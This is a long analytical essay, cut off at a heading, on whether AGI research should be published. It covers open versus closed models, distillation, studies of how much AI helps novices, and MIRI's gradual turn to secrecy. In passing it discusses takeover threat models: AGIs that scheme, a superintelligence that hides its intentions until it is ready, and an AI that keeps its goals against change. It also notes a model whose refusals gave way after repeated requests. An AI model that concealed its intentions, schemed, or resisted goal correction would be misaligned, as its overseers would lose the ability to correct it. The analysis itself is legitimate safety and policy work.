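In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that it depends on an intelligence explosion, which it barely mentions and never defends. She argued that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, we will have more than one chance to get it right.

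*Contra Collier on IABIED* takes Collier to mean that people could practise on weaker AIs and survive the failures. It agrees that such practice is useful, but denies that this gives anyone a second try. If astronomers discover an asteroid too late for more than one attempt to deflect it, earlier space missions will help, but a miss will still kill everyone. Likewise, a weak AGI that tries to take over and fails doesn't give anyone experience with an AGI strong enough to succeed. The weak AGI might not even behave the same way, since scheming is no use to a system that can't win.

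The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends the same conclusion with examples from engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to improve its battery management. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a fix, and NASA never regained contact. France had built the Maginot Line of fortifications using lessons from the First World War, but in 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest instead. Their arrival was continuous, one battalion after another, yet France still fell before it could rebuild its defences.

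These examples show that gradual trouble can be final, but not how often it is, because the projects chosen for the essay had failed for good. France also regained its freedom, with help from countries Germany hadn't conquered. Whether an AGI failure is final may similarly depend on whether anyone beyond its reach can stop it. Collier is right that slow progress would give people more chances to notice a dangerous system, but they would still have to act on what they noticed.

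### Ten builders instead of three

To see what follows if all the premises are true, suppose three groups can build an AGI without help from publications, and each has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Both numbers are invented. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid disaster is 0.95³, or about 85.7%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 14.3%.

If publication lets seven more groups build an AGI, each with the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster among the ten rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

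Openness is supposed to make each project safer, because outsiders review its work. If publication raises the number of builders from three, each with a 5% risk, to ten, review would have to cut each builder's risk to about 1.5% to keep the overall risk from rising. This figure is the value of *q* that solves (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.95³. When risks are small, if publication multiplies the number of builders by some factor, review has to divide the risk per builder by roughly the same factor.

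That assumes all ten groups let outsiders review them. If four stay closed and keep their 5% risk, the combined risk is at least 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%, even if review makes the other six perfectly safe. This is higher than the original 14.3%.

| Builders who stay closed, out of ten | Risk per open builder at which openness breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 or more | No level is low enough |

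The number of builders hardly matters if each one is almost certain to fail. With a 95% risk each, three builders give a 99.99% chance of disaster, and adding seven more barely changes it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe roughly this situation. If they are right, Dr. Good's AGI would kill everyone too, and publishing a design does harm mainly by bringing the first AGI closer.

### What the model leaves out

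The model treats failures as independent, but builders who share code may share its flaws. Bostrom raised this problem against the hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built from the same template might all have the same control flaw. He added that competition between modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species of their time.

Within the model, however, shared flaws make openness look better. If all ten builders depend on the same code and it has a 5% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the total risk is 5%, because they all fail together. Three closed builders with separate designs still give 14.3%. The two cases carry equal risk when the shared flaw accounts for about 3.9 of each open builder's five percentage points. The shared flaw probably accounts for much less in the case that worries Alexander, because Dr. Amoral's main problem is that he skipped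 testing, a risk the other builders don't share.

Shared flaws look much worse if the world can recover from one failure. If one AGI in ten goes wrong, the other nine might help contain it, but they can't if they have all gone wrong in the same way. So whether sharing code is safer depends on whether the first failure would be fatal.

The risk is also smaller if the world can recover from some failures. If only one failure in ten is final, three builders give a 1.5% chance of a final disaster and ten give 4.9%. Going from three builders to ten still roughly triples the danger, but the world will probably see some survivable failures first. If those make everyone more careful, the later builders' risks will be lower than the model assumes. Publication would help here, because builders can only learn from someone else's accident if they hear about it.

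The original three groups might also be unusually reckless. Hibbard asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good really is good. If each of the three has a 20% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 48.8%. Adding careful builders can't reduce that chance in the model, because every builder gets a turn. It could help if the first group to succeed can stop all the others. If three reckless groups at 20% then compete with seven careful ones at 5%, and each is equally likely to win, the risk is 9.5%, compared with 20% without the newcomers. Alexander would reply that the odds aren't equal, because reckless groups are faster, and it is hard to see why publication would attract mostly careful people.

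Finally, people who work on safety learn from publications too. Another suggestion in the discussion of model weights was that releasing them lets more people do safety research, and that this might outweigh the boost to capability research because safety has been so neglected. Bostrom's point that safety work is likely to be open anyway doesn't fully answer this, because researchers can share ideas freely and still have no advanced system to study.

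Better safety research could also reach builders who refuse all review, because they can read about precautions as easily as about capabilities. If published safety methods lowered everyone's risk to 1.5%, including that of the four closed groups, the total risk would be the same with openness as without it. Careless builders would adopt the methods only if they took little enough money and effort to be worth the trouble.

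### How much depends on a hard takeoff

Alexander said in Slate Star Codex that his objection depended on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. He thought that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, there will be many roughly equal AIs, and OpenAI's plan to spread them around makes sense. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI doesn't help, because very little time passes between the first useful one and the point where nobody controls any of them.

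He expected a hard takeoff partly because of evolution. By his figures, it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers had the basic principles, they could get from a cow's intelligence to a human's by simulating more neurons, and to superintelligence by adding another zero to the number. Hibbard replied that as mammal brains get larger, each neuron needs more connections, so explosive growth in the number of neurons may be difficult.

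OpenAI's discovery in 2017 that AGI would need huge amounts of computing power partly supports both Alexander and Hibbard. Alexander was right that size would matter a lot. But each tenfold increase is very expensive, which fits Hibbard's prediction that only a few institutions could afford the first human-level systems.

People at OpenAI took the objection seriously from the start. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, emailed Alexander's post to Elon Musk, a co-chair of OpenAI, and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that the article was about a hard takeoff. He said that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with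 overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe one. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, but didn't dispute either condition. Musk answered "Yup" to the proposal, which also said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever accepts most of Alexander's argument but disagrees about when it starts to apply. His plan works only if OpenAI can tell how close it is to AGI before it publishes something decisive. That would be difficult in a hard takeoff, where the final stage is short by definition, and OpenAI couldn't take back what it had already released.

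By 2026 Alexander had become neutral about open weights. He explained in Astral Codex Ten that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading lab. He wrote that people who download open weights today can use the model but can't improve on it. He put the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, so if the closed models are safe, their developers have that long to warn everyone and prepare. He also expected criminals to cause small disasters with open models before they could cause large ones, and governments to react. He made an exception for an AI takeover, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready.

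The post *Thoughts on open source AI* also describes how closed models could protect people from open ones, but its example uses a two-year lag. A six-month lag would leave much less time to find and fix everything a new model could attack.

A hard takeoff could make the open models less important. Suppose open projects were six months behind the leading closed project, and the leader went from human-level to superhuman AI in one month. The open projects would still be about five months from human level when it finished, and the outcome would depend on how careful the leader had been. This holds only while the leader keeps its methods secret. Releasing a model's weights can leave its training method private, but publishing an AGI design may not. If somebody published a cheap way to train a leading model, Dr. Amoral would no longer be six months behind.

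A critic of publication doesn't need to assume a hard takeoff, however. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage in which the cautious side might win the argument about whether to go further, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless operators run it. This could take months or years. The critic does need to assume that careless builders would pass the point of recovery before anyone stopped them, which is much more likely in a hard takeoff but could also happen in a slow one if governments did nothing. The spies don't need anyone to publish the AI either, so keeping a design closed protects people only as long as its owners can prevent its theft.

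## How easily others turn published methods into working systems

Strangers often can't build a working system from a published method, though the argument against publishing assumes they can. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought that terrorists' lack of engineering skill gave the world some protection, but they couldn't say how much. Experts were still confused even about nuclear proliferation, a relatively straightforward threat.

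It is still hard to estimate how much published methods help others build working systems, but researchers have since measured some of the factors, such as how quickly AI companies catch up with each other and how far untrained people get with a difficult laboratory procedure. The open AGI designs of Goertzel and Pitt's time are less informative. OpenCog's code has been public since 2008 and no one has turned it into a dangerous AGI, but its own developers haven't built an AGI from it either, so the reason may simply be that the design doesn't work.

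### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing or by watching others, and that they can't fully write down. In a biology laboratory, it includes keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Two people can follow the same written protocol and only one may get a result.

In one respect, AI research depends less on unwritten know-how than biology does. Source code is a complete set of instructions, and a computer runs it equally well for a novice and for its author. Training a large model from a written description is harder, because the description may not explain how to choose the data or what to do when a training run goes wrong.

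Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether AI companies with little computing power can compete with richer ones, provides indirect evidence that papers leave a lot out. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI can read everything their richer rivals publish, yet they use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments must test their own ideas, but a company that could get a complete recipe from the literature wouldn't need so many.

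Researchers also spread know-how by changing jobs and gossiping. Some of a lab's methods therefore leak even if it publishes nothing, and someone who has only read a paper still lacks some of the know-how of the lab that wrote it.

Anyone turning a published method into a working system needs data and computing power as well as skill, and some companies can afford far more computing power than others. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

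### Copying from a demonstration

If skilled people can rebuild a system just from seeing that it works, withholding the paper won't delay them for long. This is the simplest form of idea hazard, and two episodes give some evidence of how serious it is.

In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Outsiders knew the broad outline of its architecture but not the details or the training methods. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. They did the work without DeepMind's paper, which came out on 15 July 2021, the same day they published RoseTTAFold.

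The second episode concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and it published charts showing that o1 did better with more training and more time to reason. It didn't release the weights, the data or the training recipe, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

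On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed models at its release, which is exactly the number of days since the o1 preview came out. DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had. It released the weights and a paper explaining how it rewarded the model for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The paper also described approaches that hadn't worked, which can save other developers a lot of time. DeepSeek didn't release the training data.

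Other labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of its very speculative estimate for o1. Epoch has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented the technique behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

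OpenAI's o1 may have led other labs to work on similar models by convincing them that they could build one too, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. But the other labs might have been about to get there anyway. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. OpenAI also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the 130 days between that announcement and R1's release.

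On either explanation, withholding the method gained OpenAI only a few months. Keeping o1 secret and not selling it could have extended OpenAI's lead if the demonstration prompted other developers to start work, but would have achieved little if they were already close to building a similar system.

All these followers were experts. DeepSeek was in the position that most worries Shevlane and Dafoe, since it could use an idea it might not have had by itself. Its speed is good evidence of what well-equipped companies can do, and some of them may be careless, but it is not evidence that a terrorist group could have done the same.

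### Copying from papers, weights and outputs

DeepSeek released R1's weights with the paper in January 2025, which made it harder to tell what others had learned from the paper itself. By June, Alibaba and MiniMax both had open-weight reasoning models of their own. But a company can build such a model by copying a published method, starting from someone else's weights, or training on a rival model's outputs, and each approach gets around different barriers.

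A company that works from a paper has to do all the training itself. The RoseTTAFold team used 64 graphics processors for four weeks, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. On the same equipment, the computation for R1 would have taken about 220 years. A university laboratory could fully understand the R1 paper and still be unable to train such a model from scratch.

Someone who downloads the weights skips that computation, but usually doesn't get what they need to train another model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

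The weights are enough for many harmful purposes, however. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks and found that safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. The models were also cheap to run. One long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

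People who download open weights can sometimes improve the model, so Scott Alexander's claim that they can only use it is a little too strong. DeepSeek made Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, much better at mathematics by training them on the output of its own model, R1. The resulting models were still weaker than R1, so this is a way to catch up and doesn't by itself put anyone in the lead.

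Training a model on another model's output is loosely called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. On AIME, a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, while the largest of the Qwen-based distilled models listed by Epoch AI scored 72.6% and the smallest scored 28.9%. A small model can evidently learn only part of what a large one can do.

If a closed lab sells access to its model, others can distill the model by training on its output, even if the lab publishes nothing. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and alleges that MiniMax gathered at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange was about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to distill R1.

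Epoch AI thinks distillation probably helps poorer companies keep up more than copying published ideas does. One reason is that rich companies also read the academic literature and can copy any improvement that an open developer publishes. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, partly because a model also needs a great deal of its own trial and error to reason well in many settings.

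A lab can stop distillation by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers, but that is a bigger sacrifice than not publishing a paper. A lab that releases them widely shouldn't expect secrecy about its methods to preserve its whole lead.

### How far behind the open models are

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Raschka calculated this on 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

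These figures change daily, so averages over several months are more useful. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026. The gap on its own index was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The corresponding figure from October 2025 is about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research.

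| Date of measurement | What the testers measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
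| December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | 93 days |

The lag is longer for cyberattacks, where it arguably matters more. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed. The six-month lag Alexander gave for open models in general is about right for cyberattacks but roughly twice the latest general figure.

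The makers of open models use published methods, rivals' outputs and their own ideas, so the lag between closed and open models doesn't measure how long it takes to copy a paper. The lag also depends on whether companies with good models choose to release them. Baidu released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model after years of favouring closed models, and cited DeepSeek's example. A few such decisions can change the lag without anyone getting better at copying.

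The true gap may also be larger than the measured one. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

For someone who wants to misuse a model, though, the lag matters most because it is roughly how long they have to wait before they can download a model comparable to what a closed company sells today. They don't need to know how to train one.

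### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

When Goertzel and Pitt made their observation, a group without engineers had to recruit some. Such a group may now be able to ask an AI instead. The best direct test of this was in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

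The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

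AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show physical technique that text leaves out.

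The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

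The results from the group without AI show what untrained people can do with public knowledge. In that group, 55% managed to grow cells, which was supposed to require a mentor, but most then failed at later tasks. So tacit knowledge was a barrier, though not always where the experts expected it, and a few people got past it with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory. Even they didn't carry out a complete project, because the researchers had supplied the materials and simplified some steps.

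The trial's models are also old by now. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. A higher general score doesn't mean that Kimi K2.6 would be better at teaching laboratory work, but the 2025 result is too old to measure what AI can do for a novice today.

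AI can help more easily with AI research than with biology because AI research has no physical steps. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can write the code and run the experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

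EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes a second OpenAI report, published on 18 November, with more detailed figures. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that the rise may partly reflect changes in what its researchers delegate, not just better agents.

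A success rate of 46% is very useful to an expert, who can find and fix the failures, but much less useful to a novice who can't. Suppose that rebuilding a published system takes five such tasks in a row, that a novice can't fix any failures, and that the chances are independent. The novice would succeed about 2% of the time (0.46⁵), compared with 0.06% at March's rate. Doubling the success rate on each task made the whole project 32 times as likely to work, and at 90% per task it would work 59% of the time. If agents keep improving, the skill barrier could therefore seem reliable until shortly before it fails. Real novices can also retry, which helps when a failure is obvious, such as a program crash.

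In software security, AI can already turn published information into working attacks. Developers of the Firefox web browser publish the fix for a flaw before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had done this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers ran the experiment, so it doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. But it weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's example of publication that helps defenders, because a fix can take weeks and an attacker with such a model may need less time.

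### Computing power and data

A group that uses AI agents to make up for a shortage of skilled engineers needs money to run them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000, well above the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as typical yearly pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic.

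Training a leading model still costs far more than that, and this barrier has held up best, though it doesn't stop a careless company with a large budget. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, even if they copy and distill as much as they can, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that changes this.

Data is a less certain barrier. Anyone can collect text from the web, and distillation provides more. But a company with many users can also learn from how they respond to its model, and an outsider can't get those responses from a paper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on this feedback could give closed labs an advantage over open ones.

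The cost of running a model protects people for a much shorter time than the cost of training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of the best models within a year of their release. If that continued to hold for AGI, and somebody released the weights of the smaller version, people with no training budget could be running one at home about a year after the first AGI.

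## How the Singularity Institute became more discreet

The Singularity Institute had to decide what to publish long before anyone measured how quickly AI methods spread. In its early years it published its design ideas openly online. By 2018, renamed MIRI, it was withholding most of its research by default. For much of the time in between, outsiders had to guess its policy from what it funded and what its staff wrote in online discussions.

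### Open designs and the break with OpenCog

When Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, they wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. If that were true, there would be no safety reason to hide a design, because anyone who got it to work would have made something good.

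In 2001 the institute released Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for designing an AI's goals. Studying the problem convinced him that his original assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute shifted its focus from speeding up AI to making it safe.

This didn't make the institute secretive straight away. Yudkowsky later publicly described "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. In 2008, about five years after its change of focus, the institute helped pay for OpenCog, whose code anyone could download.

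In his 2010 essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel described how this support ended. The relationship shrank after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, and the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up his title as Director of Research but stayed on as an adviser, and he thought the confusion over who directed what was ordinary in a small start-up. He didn't say that anyone had objected to OpenCog's public code, so his account doesn't support reading the break as a first step towards the institute's later secrecy.

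### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel is also the source for the claim that the institute's beliefs ought to have stopped it from publishing. His version of the argument for the Scary Idea has four claims, which he had picked up from people around the institute:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
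- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AGI's design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and was much less impressed by the others. He thought human values were robust because they had changed many times and already took many forms. He had no strong sense of what would happen if an AGI that seemed friendly went through a hard takeoff. He thought even a proof of friendliness might not last, because a proof about a real machine has to assume some laws of physics, which physicists keep revising.

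He wanted people to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide what to do next, which might include a pause. He admitted that this plan makes no sense to someone who accepts the Scary Idea, since one of the toddlers might rapidly become superintelligent. But he thought delay could also lead to deaths, because advanced AGI could cure diseases that people are dying of now.

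Goertzel's conclusion that believers in the Scary Idea should stop publishing AGI theory also depends on the unstated assumption that somebody else would use the theory before anyone had a provably safe design. He reported that the institute's researchers were avoiding practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea, but he didn't say they had stopped publishing theory.

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt remarked, again as outsiders, that the institute now preferred closed approaches. By then, the institute's own staff were discussing the question and hadn't settled it.

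### Differential progress

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in 2012, wanted safety research to go faster and capability research to go slower. *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of an online book, calls this differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, the aim is to know how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone can build an arbitrary one. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had recommended this approach in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, and he defended it against a sceptical AGI researcher in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). He complained that almost all the money for AGI was going into capabilities.

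A researcher can use this idea to decide what to publish. Suppose that capability researchers are 25 years from AGI and safety researchers need 30 years, so that AGI arrives five years too early. Publishing a result that saves the safety researchers four years and the capability researchers one year would cut the gap to two years. If the result saves both groups four years, the gap stays at five years and AGI arrives sooner. Some results are therefore useful for safety but still not worth publishing. However, nobody knows these numbers, and a researcher who is proud of a result will probably overestimate how much it helps safety.

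Also in 2012, Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of strategic questions, and asked readers which ones they could make progress on. He wanted to know which open problems were safe to discuss, because research on AI risk might create information hazards. His examples included decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and questions about government intervention. He also asked about "acausal trade", which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other. Elsewhere on the list, he asked how much a team developing Friendly AI would have to spend on security and how anyone could be sure its members were altruistic. The public list was also a small attention hazard, because anyone could see from it which subjects he suspected were dangerous.

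### Why research on safety can be dangerous

To specify what a safe AGI should do, researchers have to understand much about how an AGI would work. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often wrote about AI risk on the website LessWrong, used coherent extrapolated volition as an example. An AI can't work out what people would want unless its designers know what a preference is. That question leads to decision theory, which in turn leads to the problem of how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out yet. Solving these problems would also help someone build any AGI, friendly or not. Dai had come to suspect that research on decision theory was dangerous, but he admitted he was having trouble getting even himself to stop.

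The danger is greatest if safety has to be part of the design from the start, as Yudkowsky believed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI and some of its critics. Yudkowsky told them he had never had much hope of finding an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe, because the project would need to have worked very carefully from the start. On this view, safety research is largely about working out how to build an AGI properly, and a careless builder could use its findings about AGI and ignore the rest.

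The critics thought safety was easier to separate from the rest of an AI's design. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it in a system's development. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because its vision system used statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about vision systems but much more nervous about any part that could change how the AI modified itself. If Steinhardt was right, researchers could publish many safety methods without revealing much about how to build an AGI.

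Dai also worried about the people safety problems attract. Some mathematicians would join because the mathematics was interesting, and they might keep working on a problem even after it turned out to help AGI in general. Others would find that they had to solve a capability problem first, and switch to working on that. They would publish their results, which would draw in more people. In 2013 he asked Muehlhauser how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that their work was doing harm. Muehlhauser said he now understood the worry and suggested that they discuss it in person with Yudkowsky.

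### A private team or a public field

A small private team avoids much of this problem because it can choose its members and withhold its results. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky seemed pretty set on such a "basement-style" team, while he himself was still looking at alternatives. But Dai pointed out that the institute was already supporting research associates who were free to publish, and encouraging public research on Friendly AI by listing open problems. He couldn't understand why its leaders were encouraging public research if they knew it was hard to stop once it had started.

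Another LessWrong writer, Vladimir Nesov, thought the institute should work openly at first and privately later. He argued that without an open effort first, a closed project would probably never get started. Open research would produce enough theory to persuade brilliant young mathematicians to join, and it would show when the ideas were clear enough for a private team to take over. He thought an open project would be a bad idea near the end, but there was practically no theory yet, so he didn't think it was time to stop working openly.

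Nesov put the chance that nobody would ever solve the problem at about 95% if people started working on it right away, and at 97% if they waited until someone could run a copy of a human brain on a computer. By his estimates, starting early raised the chance of success from 3% to 5%, and he thought this was worth having even if it also made an unfriendly AI more likely in the near future.

Dai replied that an open field would keep going after the institute stopped encouraging it, so the institute would have to stop well before the private team began. The institute might also decide never to build an AGI, and then the open phase would have created a field for nothing. Sutskever's later plan for OpenAI to become less open as it approached AGI has a similar timing problem, but OpenAI could at least stop its own publications, whereas Nesov's plan relies on stopping other people's.

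In early 2013, Muehlhauser said that the institute had to decide case by case what to keep secret. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish one particular piece of research. He added that many questions carried little risk and that the institute planned to discuss those in public. He didn't say what the research was, so his answer is evidence that the institute had something it might withhold, but not that it had an AGI design. He expected that any AGI design by the institute would probably not be ahead of other people's.

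If somebody else builds the first AGI, a safety method known only to the institute won't protect anyone. Muehlhauser's answer to this problem was to build relationships with the leading AGI researchers and share safety work with them, while being careful about information hazards. This approach depends on the institute being able to trust those researchers with the work.

### Pei Wang's objection

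Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University and editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that Muehlhauser had the order of research wrong, because nobody could know how to make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. The goals of a system that adapts in this way change with its experience, so its designers can't fix them in advance. He thought people would make an AGI safe mainly by educating it, and would learn how to do this from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from their children.

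Wang argued that greater safety could come only from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether, by the same reasoning, people should try to make the bird flu virus that Ron Fouchier had altered even deadlier. He said he wasn't comparing AGI to a supervirus in general and only wanted to understand why Wang rejected his recommendation.

The flu example shows that Wang's principle fails as a general rule, but not that AGI research is similarly dangerous. Everyone already knew that flu viruses kill people, while Wang and Muehlhauser couldn't agree on what an AGI would be. Wang didn't answer the question about flu. He said that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other researchers to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research.

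Muehlhauser's stronger reply was that many safety problems can be studied without an AGI. For example, nobody can tell an AGI to do what humans want without knowing what humans want, and philosophers can work on that now. He also disputed how far an AGI's goals would drift. He argued that an advanced AGI would try to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Wang thought that even an AGI with the right goals could do damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

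One reader of the dialogue noticed that Wang's argument could justify giving up on safety research without justifying further capability research. If making an AGI is like raising a child, but with a far less predictable result, perhaps nobody should do it.

Wang and the institute's more cautious members agreed that people have to understand AGI to make it safe. Wang concluded that they should get on with building it, while someone like Dai concluded that even safety research could bring a dangerous AGI closer.

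### Public mathematics, with a safety check

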